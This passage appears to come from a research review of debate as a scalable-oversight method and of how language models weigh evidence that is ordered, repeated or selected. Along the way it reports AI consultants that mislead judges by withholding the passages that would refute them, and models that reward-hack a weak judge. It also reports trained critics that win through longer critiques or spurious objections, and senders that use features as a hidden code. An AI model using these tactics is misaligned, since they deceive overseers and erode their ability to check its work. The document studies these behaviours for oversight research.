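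Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, study selection on its own, with senders who can show only real parts of an image or record. Arthur must classify the input from only the part, or feature, that a sender shows him. One sender, Merlin, picks a feature to help him find the right class, and the other, Morgana, picks one to mislead him. Arthur doesn't know which sender chose the feature, and may answer "Don't know!"

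The aim is to make Merlin's features trustworthy explanations of Arthur's decisions. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could use features as a code. If pictures of boats and of islands all contain both sea and sky, Merlin can show the sea for boats and the sky for islands. Arthur will always be right, although neither feature distinguishes the classes. Morgana can break the code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat.

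Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census records. They trained Arthur to accept only men and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin showed Arthur education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur still discriminated by sex. When Arthur was also trained to resist Morgana, Merlin either revealed the person's sex or, under a heavier penalty, could no longer help Arthur tell men from women.

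Morgana doesn't always break the code. In another example, class A has six images with one fish each and one image with six fruits. Class B has six images with one fruit each and one image with six fish. Each fish and each fruit appears in exactly one image of each class, so knowing that an image contains a particular fish doesn't help identify its class. Suppose Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever he can, and Arthur answers A when shown a fish and B when shown a fruit. On the twelve images with one object, Morgana has nothing else to show, so Arthur is right. She can fool him only on the two images with six objects, so he is right on six-sevenths of the images.

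The information comes from Merlin's choice of image parts, not from the fish. If Merlin picks at random when an image has several fish, he is six times as likely to show Arthur a particular fish when the image is from class A as when it is from class B. Selection-aware updating therefore gives class A a probability of 6/7, while naive updating gives it 1/2. Arthur is right to be fairly confident, but it would be a mistake to take the fish itself as the reason for his decision.

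Wäldchen and colleagues trace this to asymmetric feature correlation, which occurs when a set of features is concentrated in a few images of one class but spread over many images of the other. For a single fish, the relevant ratio is

P(image has this fish | class B, image has a fish) / P(image has this fish | class A, image has a fish) = 1 / (1/6) = 6.

For each set and class, the largest such ratio for each image that has a feature from the set is averaged over those images. The full measure, κ, is the highest of these averages. Here κ is 6. With 99 fish and 99 fruits arranged in the same way, it would be 99. Arthur would then be wrong on only 1% of images, but the features would still be uninformative.

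A low error rate therefore guarantees informative features only if κ is small. Let the precision of Merlin's features be the average probability that another image with the same feature belongs to the same class. If the classes are equally common and Morgana is as good as Merlin at finding features that convince Arthur, then

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − κε_s / (1 − ε_c + κε_s),

where ε_c is how often Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the right class and ε_s is how often Morgana convinces him of the wrong one, each taken for the class where it is higher. Both are 1/7 in the fish example, so the formula guarantees a precision of only 0.36, and the true value is 0.5. If κ were 1, it would guarantee 0.71. Wäldchen and colleagues have no practical way to measure κ for complex data. They conjecture that even where it is large, Merlin would struggle to find the features that exploit it.

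They also show that the guarantee doesn't hold for debate, where the judge sees both senders' evidence together. In a simplified version of their counterexample, each item is a pair of consecutive numbers, and its class depends on whether the smaller number is odd or even. Every number except those at the ends of the range appears in one pair of each class, so seeing it alone doesn't reveal the class. Merlin always shows the smaller number, and Arthur treats any number he sees alone as the smaller of its pair. If the pair is 3 and 4, Merlin shows 3. Morgana can only repeat the 3 or add the 4, and Arthur identifies the pair either way. He is always right, even though a number like 3 wouldn't reveal the class to someone who didn't know that Merlin shows the smaller one.

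## Debate experiments with human and AI judges

The proofs about debate assume that judges follow the rules and debaters play well, so experiments are needed to test whether real judges reach the truth. The earliest experiment, by Irving and colleagues in 2018, isolated selective presentation with a game in which debaters could choose which parts of the evidence to show but could not lie about it.

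### True pixels of a hidden digit

The evidence is an image of a handwritten digit in light pixels on a black background. Two search programs see the whole image. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing single light pixels to a judge, an image classifier that sees only those pixels. The judge decides after four or six pixels.

Irving and colleagues trained the judge on randomly chosen light pixels before the debates, then kept it fixed. The judge therefore updates naively, treating every pixel as if it were chosen at random. The debaters can test thousands of continuations against this judge before choosing each pixel.

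| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, lie fixed in advance | Honest side wins, lie not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The liar does much worse if it must name its digit at the start. Suppose the image is a 4 and the liar says 9. The judge then compares only those two digits, and the honest debater can concentrate on pixels that tell them apart. A liar who names nothing wins whenever the judge's best guess out of all ten digits is wrong. It can start by revealing pixels that suggest a 9, then switch to a 7 if the honest debater's pixels make a 9 unlikely. Committing to a digit hurts the liar even though Irving and colleagues let it use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best on each image.

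The 59.4% and 88.9% figures aren't directly comparable, because the judge chooses among ten digits in one case and between two in the other. The last column gives a fair comparison, since the judge there always chooses among ten. Debate in that column beats random pixels by 15 points with six pixels and by about 11 with four. So an honest opponent who picks half of the evidence can more than make up for a dishonest one who picks the other half, even when the judge knows nothing about selection. Irving and colleagues report no game in which the liar picked every pixel, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm selection does when nobody opposes it.

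When the dishonest debater won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters may show only light pixels. Most of a 5 fits inside an 8, so nearly any light pixel of the 5 is consistent with the lie. The best proof that the digit isn't an 8 is a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the honest debater could not show one.

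Irving and colleagues also built a version in which people argue in words about whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog. Each debater may reveal only one pixel per debate. If one debater says that a certain pixel is green and the other doesn't reveal that pixel to disprove the claim, the judge can assume it is true. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult.

### Quoting from a story the judge has not read

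Later experiments replaced the image with a science-fiction short story of several thousand words. The debaters, who have read the story, argue over two possible answers to a question about its plot before a judge who has not read it. Software marks exact quotations as verified, so the debaters can choose which passages to quote but cannot forge them. They can otherwise write whatever they like.

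These studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The researchers assign the expert the wrong answer half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited most of their human experts from New York University's debate team and also tried OpenAI's GPT-4 as the expert. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the later GPT-4-Turbo and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument.

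| Study | Experts | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% |

Without any help, Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% and their AI judges 48%. An AI judge that read the whole story scored 92.5%. With debate, AI judges scored about 17 points below that because they saw only what the two sides chose to show.

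Debate with GPT-4 did not make judges more accurate in the earlier study, mainly because GPT-4 was a poor deceiver and judges could usually catch it without an opponent's help. It quoted less than half as much as the human experts and often repeated itself. When it argued alone as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and only 74% if it defended the right one.

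### How consultants hid the relevant passage

Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time. Judges made more mistakes in consultancies than in debates even though they read more of the story's actual text (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%), so the consultants did not succeed by quoting too little.

Michael and colleagues examined why judges reached mistaken verdicts. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts from consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. That sample had only about 25 verdicts, but Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of a larger one. Their AI consultants quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. Judges asked for contrary passages but usually didn't get them. They could infer little from this, because an honest consultant would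 have had no such passages to show. The receiver in Dye's disclosure game faces the same difficulty.

In debates, the most common mistakes were made by the honest debater, who argued for the right answer. This debater had overlooked or misused important evidence in 46% of the mistaken verdicts in the first study, and had chosen quotations badly in 67% of those in the second. An opponent can protect the judge from an omission only by finding and quoting the missing passage, and only if the judge lets the debate run long enough. In a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts in the first study, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

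Khan and colleagues then made the experts more persuasive by choosing their arguments from more drafts. The judges' accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy, where the extra drafts helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. A consultant trained only to win approval might therefore become more misleading as it improved.

### Quotations compared with arguments

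Verified quotations help a judge only if the judge gives them more weight than the surrounding text. Khan and colleagues had to tell their judges to trust only verified quotations. Some AI judges still believed unverified ones, so the researchers revised the instructions to make this rarer. The accuracies above therefore come from judges who were told which evidence was genuine, whereas a model reading an ordinary web page has no such labels.

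Khan and colleagues also tested AI judges on quotations alone, arguments alone, and both together. In both debate and consultancy, accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. So commentary helped the dishonest side more than the honest one, and selected passages misled judges less without it. This comparison comes close to separating selection from rhetoric, but isolating the harm from selection would also require judges who saw randomly chosen passages, as the pixel judge saw randomly chosen pixels.

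*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, keeping the facts the same and changing how a debater argues from them. Language models debated four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and neither was allowed to invent facts. Each side opened with facts selected to suit its case, and these openings were identical in every version of a story.

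The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches in one of four ways: making them longer, adding technical-sounding language, adding logical fallacies, or rearranging them so that an early point would dominate. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers rewrote the honest and the dishonest side equally often, so this shift measures how much the rewriting influenced verdicts, not how accurate the verdicts were.

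Liu and colleagues had already screened the debates on six AI models. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the rewritten side and moved none the other way, and they regenerated the rest. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from debates that had already swayed at least one model, and a typical attempt might have a smaller effect. Presentation alone probably doesn't explain the whole effect either, because the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason and the fallacious ones contained bad reasoning. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant by itself.

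Two other findings are harder to interpret. People were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, and the honest side spoke first in only two of the four, so those two may have been easier to solve. Participants who correctly identified the rewritten side were also less likely to have voted for it (48%, against 63% of the others). Noticing the technique may have protected them. But Liu and colleagues asked about it only after the verdict, when people who had rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

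### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Omission cannot mislead a judge who sees all the evidence in the same way, so experiments that give the judge everything mostly test the judge's own ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested four AI judges on nine sets of questions, some with all the evidence visible to the judge and some without. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every set. In the more demanding comparison, with a judge answering unaided, debate was clearly better when the debaters could quote from an article the judge had not seen, except with the weakest judge. Judges did better still when they read the article themselves. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped slightly or not at all, and it made the strongest judge less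 accurate.

In another part of the study, the expert model chose which answer to defend. As a lone consultant, it convinced judges about equally well whether its choice was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, judges were much better at noticing its wrong choices but somewhat less likely to accept its right ones.

People face a similar trade-off with a model they know is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people discuss difficult questions with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments did not improve their accuracy overall, but did improve it on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, participants who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

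Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who begin with a mistaken belief. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about and wrote 100 pairs of statements about them, each with one true and one false statement. For example, someone who believes supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a statement about how the United States regulated them. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with the wrong general belief.

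Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = .028), while those who dealt with a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is good evidence that reading a debate improved people's answers, but weaker evidence that debate leaves people better informed than consultancy does. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the 9-point gap between their final scores could easily have arisen by chance. The debate group's final score was also not far above guessing.

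The AI judges started with much higher scores, probably because they had met most of the facts in training.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |

Only GPT-5.2's change is statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall could be due to chance, though its accuracy also fell with a consultant, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041). Three small open models got worse after debate, and Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

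Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4 judges assigned the false belief were right 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% afterwards, so hearing both sides seems to have entrenched the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges assigned the false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results may reflect how the judges followed instructions more than what they believed, because they were told both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to abandon it if the debate gave them good enough reasons.

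Adding judges helped people more than models. When the researchers combined human verdicts and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of AI judges gained little from the debates. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a case, a lone correct judge abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone incorrect judge adopted it only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so relying on other copies to outvote a mistaken one is a weak safeguard.

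None of this tests omission directly, because the debaters had no private document to quote from and nothing marked their true statements as true. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief the judge already holds.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer one explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. They gave judges programming problems and visual logic puzzles, each with a solution proposed by a stronger model. In consultancy, the stronger model defends its solution alone. In debate, a second copy of that model critiques the solution and may agree or disagree with it, so neither copy has to argue for something it considers false.

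The researchers scored the judges from 0 to 100, giving right and wrong solutions equal weight so that a judge couldn't do well by accepting everything. A critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, although a simpler prompt halved the gain in one of them. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings. Where it helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions.

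According to Elasky and colleagues, two conditions separate the successes from the failures. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and summarised its disagreement as if it were testimony. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successes also involved the most capable models. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal neither helped nor hurt.

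The second condition also matters for selective presentation. A judge who can see the program can check a critic's claim that "the third test case fails." To check a critic's claim that a seller has left out six signs, the judge needs access to the box. Verified quotations gave the story judges a substitute for that access.

### Training a model to win

The experiments above mostly used models without further training, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model scores a second model's answers and training reinforces the high-scoring ones. The second model tends to find wrong answers that the judge scores highly, which is known as reward hacking.

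Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker, fixed judge. In ordinary RLAIF, scores kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, a role in which it was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

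Debate's peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The steadiness matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs without word limits, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every case. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. The researchers think that training with debate will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless something restrains the players. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the trained model solved more problems but its critic learned to win with spurious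 objections.

The judge in these runs could read the whole written solution, so the critic's job was to point out visible errors. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had earlier tested debate with evidence hidden from the judge, training debaters on questions about stories. Carro and colleagues report that this training made the judge more accurate, which is consistent with what Khan and colleagues found when they selected the most persuasive drafts.

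## Experiments on order, repetition and selection of evidence

As the diamond example showed, a reasoner's conclusion should not change with the order of the evidence if that order carries no information, or with a second report of the same fact if that report adds nothing new. Several groups have measured how far language models depart from this standard.

Today's blood test should count for more than last year's because it is more recent, wherever it appears on the page. Two witnesses who agree should count as two pieces of evidence if both saw the event, but as only one if one is repeating what the other said. A fair experiment therefore has to hold the dates and origins of the evidence fixed, or tell the model what they are.

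### The same evidence in a different order

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from published biology data. A model reads a list of experimental results and gives the probability that a related hypothesis is true, for example that a certain drug lowers a gene's activity. To look for order effects, the researchers placed one highly relevant result that supported the hypothesis first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten. The other nine results were neutral and stayed in the same order.

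The researchers measured the difference in decibans, a logarithmic scale on which adding ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten. The last column of the table converts the difference into a probability, for a model that would give the hypothesis 50% if the key result came later in the list. Ibis0 is a set of models the researchers trained for this task, starting from the open model Qwen3-30B.

| Model | Extra weight when the result comes first (decibans) | Probability when it comes first |
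|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier version | +1.01 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | +0.69 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | +0.20 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | 48.4% |

These effects are small, and GPT-5.6-sol's is indistinguishable from zero. The classifier, which outputs a number without writing any text, made the most accurate forecasts but also had the largest order effect, so a model can be accurate on average and still be inconsistent. However, the test is mild, because nine of the ten results are neutral and none of them conflicts with the tenth.

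Igoe and colleagues also paired a supporting result with an equal and opposite one. Together, the two should shift a model's belief by the sum of their separate effects. GPT-5.6-sol missed that sum by only 0.26 decibans and Claude Opus 5 by 1.55, but Qwen3-30B without reasoning missed it by 7.54, a factor of almost six in the odds. For a model like Qwen3-30B, the weight of an unfavourable result depends heavily on the other evidence presented with it.

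Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested how models respond to conflicting paragraphs from web pages, using 1,635 yes-or-no questions such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Naphade recorded the answers of Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-R1-8B, Qwen3-32B and a version of Gemini 2.5 without any documents, then showed each model one paragraph that agreed with its answer and one that disagreed. The models generally kept their answers more often when the agreeing paragraph came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, the chance of keeping its answer was 3.5% higher.

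Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, found the opposite. They gave seven open-weight models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, a written summary and a series of measurements that pointed to opposite forecasts of a risk, only one of which was right. Nearly all the models were more accurate when the correct source came last. The effect was greatest when correct measurements conflicted with a wrong forecast from a software tool. Some of the Qwen3 and Gemma models were almost never right when the measurements came before the tool's forecast, but did much better when the measurements came after it.

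Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, had models from the Llama, GPT and Qwen families predict the rest of an unknown curve from points shown one at a time. The models' final predictions could change with the order of the points. As a control, the researchers gave the same points to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting a curve and estimating its uncertainty. Its final estimate was the same in any order because it depends only on which points it is given.

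The models' confidence also fell and then recovered as points accumulated, while the Gaussian process's confidence only rose. When the least informative points came first, the fall came later, so the models stayed confident in a poor first guess for longer. A sender who had to disclose everything could still benefit from putting those points first if the receiver was likely to decide before reaching the end.

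### Why early evidence wins in some studies and late evidence in others

Much of the disagreement arises because different models can respond in opposite ways to the same test. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) found that ChatGPT favoured the evidence it read first, while PaLM2 and Llama2-7B leaned towards later evidence.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar split among newer models. They used short scenarios containing conflicting reports about a fact, such as an object's location. Changing the order of the reports shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 percentage points in one direction and InternVL3.5-14B's by 39.4 points in the other. The shift was 13.8 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.7, 1.0 for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.2 for GPT-6 Sol.

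These scenarios vary the time of each event independently of its position in the text, so they can also distinguish a reasonable preference for recent events from a preference for later sentences. GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 99.8 points when the event times changed and barely shifted when the text order changed. Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted strongly in both cases.

Reasoning before answering also seems to matter. In the biology test, it shifted weight away from the first result by about half a deciban, both in the original Qwen3 and in the version trained for the task. Naphade found that reasoning made almost no difference, but asked for it only after the model had answered. But a model that answers without reasoning doesn't always favour early evidence. Carletti and colleagues read each answer directly from the model's probabilities for "A" and "B", so the model couldn't reason first,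 and found that it favoured late evidence.

Irrelevant surrounding text can change the size of the order effect. When Zhang and colleagues added material unrelated to the question, the effect fell from 41.8 to 16.0 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 26.7 to 11.7 points in Qwen3.6-27B, but rose in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

Models may also respond to order differently in the two tasks. In Naphade's task, the first paragraph either supports or challenges an answer the model already holds, so an early supporting paragraph may make the model less likely to change that answer. Carletti and colleagues' models forecast a risk that changes over time, so they may treat the last source as an update even if both sources cover the same period. These explanations are guesses, since none of the studies ran both tasks on the same models.

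A sender therefore can't rely on a general rule such as "put the best evidence first", and would have to experiment on the particular model. The sender would gain little from doing so with several of the newest models tested. But the tests used short, tidy lists of evidence, and models may have more trouble keeping track of evidence from a long web search.

### Copies that pass for confirmation

Repetition often happens without anyone planning it, because newspapers reprint agency stories and share articles with other papers under the same owner. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet.

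They then tested whether models treat such copies as independent support. They invented people and false claims about them, so that no model could already know the answer, and showed each model one report or several identical ones. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies from three outlets, with a note that all reprint one story |
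|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% |

Becoming more confident in a claim after reading the same words again is a mistake, but accepting it after one report isn't necessarily one, since the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The two small models became much more confident after repetition, while the increases for the two Gemini models could be due to chance. Having to choose between true and false doesn't fully explain the effect. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of claims after one report and for 4% after three copies.

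For Llama 3.2, only the number of outlets mattered, as three copies from one outlet persuaded it no more often than a single report. More copies did not always raise acceptance either, and phi4's rate fell back to 50% with ten copies.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that consistently responded to being told about the copying, but it overcorrected. It accepted 64% of claims after a single report and none after three acknowledged copies, as if the copying were itself a reason for doubt. A table showing that all three reports came from the same wire story had nearly the same effect, even though the table didn't explain what that meant.

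A sender would have no reason to supply such a table, and could reword the copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim after three differently worded reports, and 36% of claims when told in a note that the reports were rewrites of one story.

Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer, either all different or all paraphrases of one. In every model, paraphrases changed the answer more often than different documents did, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, changed its answer on 69.8% of questions with paraphrases and 62.9% with different documents.

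This probably overstates the power of repetition. An OpenAI model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents were paragraphs from web pages, and the labelling models had rated three-quarters of those paragraphs weak. Some paraphrases may have been persuasive because they were clearer. Naphade's appendix also describes the result more cautiously, saying that paraphrases often match or approach the power of distinct documents. The safer conclusion is that one argument in several wordings can persuade these models about as well as several different arguments.

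Opposing evidence reduced the effect. When the models began with one document on each side, Llama-3.1-70B gave more weight to distinct documents than to paraphrases, but the smaller models did not do so consistently.

A user can't reliably find out which document most affected a model's decision by asking the model. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its decision most if it were removed, then removed each one to check. The model's answer was correct on 26% of questions.

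### Double counting measured against exact answers

Reports with a common origin can still differ. If two journalists interview the same witness, each may misunderstand something different. The second article then adds some information, but less than a second witness would. To judge whether a model weighs such reports correctly, a researcher needs to know exactly how much evidence each one adds.

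Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, created problems where this is possible. Two sources each produce three reports about a yes-or-no question, and every report has a 0.65 chance of being correct. The researchers varied the correlation between the correctness of reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0, the reports err independently, and at 1, the second and third reports from each source add no information.

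Suppose the prior is 50% and all three reports from one source are positive. If their errors are independent, the odds are (0.65/0.35)³, or about 6.4 to 1, so the probability is 86%. If the second and third reports add no information, the correct probability is 65%. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports are equivalent to, and the weight Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them.

| Dependence | Correct weight | Correct probability | Haiku 5.5's weight |
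|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 |

When the pieces of evidence were fully dependent, Haiku 5.5 counted one piece nearly three times, which would raise its estimate to about 86% when the right answer was 65%. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B, also over-counted heavily, with weights of 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna erred differently, often just repeating the prior.

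Claude Opus 5.5's answers fell within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but two of 2,976 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol's did in all but one. Both models also treated a paraphrase of a report the same way as a verbatim copy. So the double counting that Naphade and Metales et al. found in older models isn't inevitable. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol may have done better than Haiku 5.5 and Luna partly because they could reason before answering, while the other two had reasoning switched off.

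The prompt gave all the models a great deal of help by stating how reliable the reports were, which ones shared a source and how strongly they depended on one another. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues replaced the figures for dependence with a verbal description. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then matched the exact posterior in only 319 and 435 of 998 problems. This doesn't show that they reasoned badly, because the exact posterior relied on figures they no longer had. But the follow-up is closer to what a model faces on the web, where a sender who rewrites one story five times won't disclose it.

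The correct weights show that telling a model to count each source once is the right remedy only when a source's extra reports add no information. Otherwise, the model discards real evidence.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that some models can also recognise a shared origin in a short story. Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by 2.0 points when a report was repeated, by 5.7 when a second speaker relayed it, and by 58.7 when the second speaker reported a separate observation. For GPT-6 Sol, the difference between a shared and a separate origin was 42.3 points in this test, but only 0.7 in another part of the study that also varied the sources' track records and the quality of their evidence. A model may therefore discount copies in one setting but not in another.

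### Knowing which source is better and acting on it

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models use a source's track record. In the test, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports, and the other in four of eight, no better than chance. The researchers then swapped the two records and left everything else unchanged. A receiver with no other information should switch sides every time, a shift of 100 points, although the researchers do not score either choice as correct.

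| Model | Correctly identified the better record | Shift when the records were exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

Almost all these models could identify the source with the better record, but some ignored this when choosing which source to rely on. Testing whether models can identify the better source would therefore not reveal which ones a poor source could mislead. GPT-6 Sol did better than one might expect from the earlier finding that newer models were no better at weighing reliable sources. However, this test gave the track record in the prompt, while the earlier one required models to know or infer how reliable each source was.

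Explicit warnings had a modest effect on the small models that Carletti and colleagues tested. One version included a note that the observations behind the written summary were incomplete or corrupted. In another, half the measurements were missing. Most of the models followed these signs of unreliability less consistently than they followed dates.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested a subtler cue, whether new information was worded as hearsay. Models estimated the probability of an everyday conclusion, such as that it had rained, given that the ground was wet. They then received a fact that strengthened or weakened the conclusion, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The new information moved the estimates in the expected direction by an average of 16 to 29 points, depending on the model. The hearsay wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to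 8.9 points in 13 of 15 model configurations, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Most models give hearsay somewhat less weight, but the data can't show whether they reduce it by the right amount, because they record only the direction in which each fact should move the estimate. In at least seven configurations, the hearsay wording also made estimates more likely to move in the wrong direction, which simple discounting would not explain. The wording attributes the facts to "someone", who, unlike a seller, has no apparent stake in the conclusion.

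### Evidence that an interested party has chosen

A model that follows track records as closely as GPT-6 Sol does might side with the clever arguer over an honest inspector, because the arguer never says anything false and the inspector occasionally makes mistakes. None of the cues above reveals how the arguer decides what to mention.

None of the persuasion games described earlier directly tested whether models account for how true evidence was selected. A limited search found no other experiment that did, though one may exist.

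*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gave models accurate but incomplete evidence. Their confidence rose slightly, in much the same pattern as with the full evidence. This may be reasonable, since part of a sound case should usually raise confidence somewhat. It would be an error if someone had removed the rest because it pointed the other way, but in this experiment nobody with a stake in the answer chose what to leave out.

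Selection may mislead models more than the earlier calculations imply, because models tend to overreact to evidence. Igoe and colleagues compared the changes in each model's probabilities with the changes that the actual outcomes justified. Every model overreacted on average, though for one version of Ibis0 the excess was small enough to be due to chance. Qwen3-30B without reasoning changed its estimates about eight times too much, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol fell between these extremes. A diamond buyer who overreacted by a factor of two would treat four signs as eight, and naive updating would then give a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.84. The sender would therefore need fewer favourable facts to bring the buyer to any given level of confidence.

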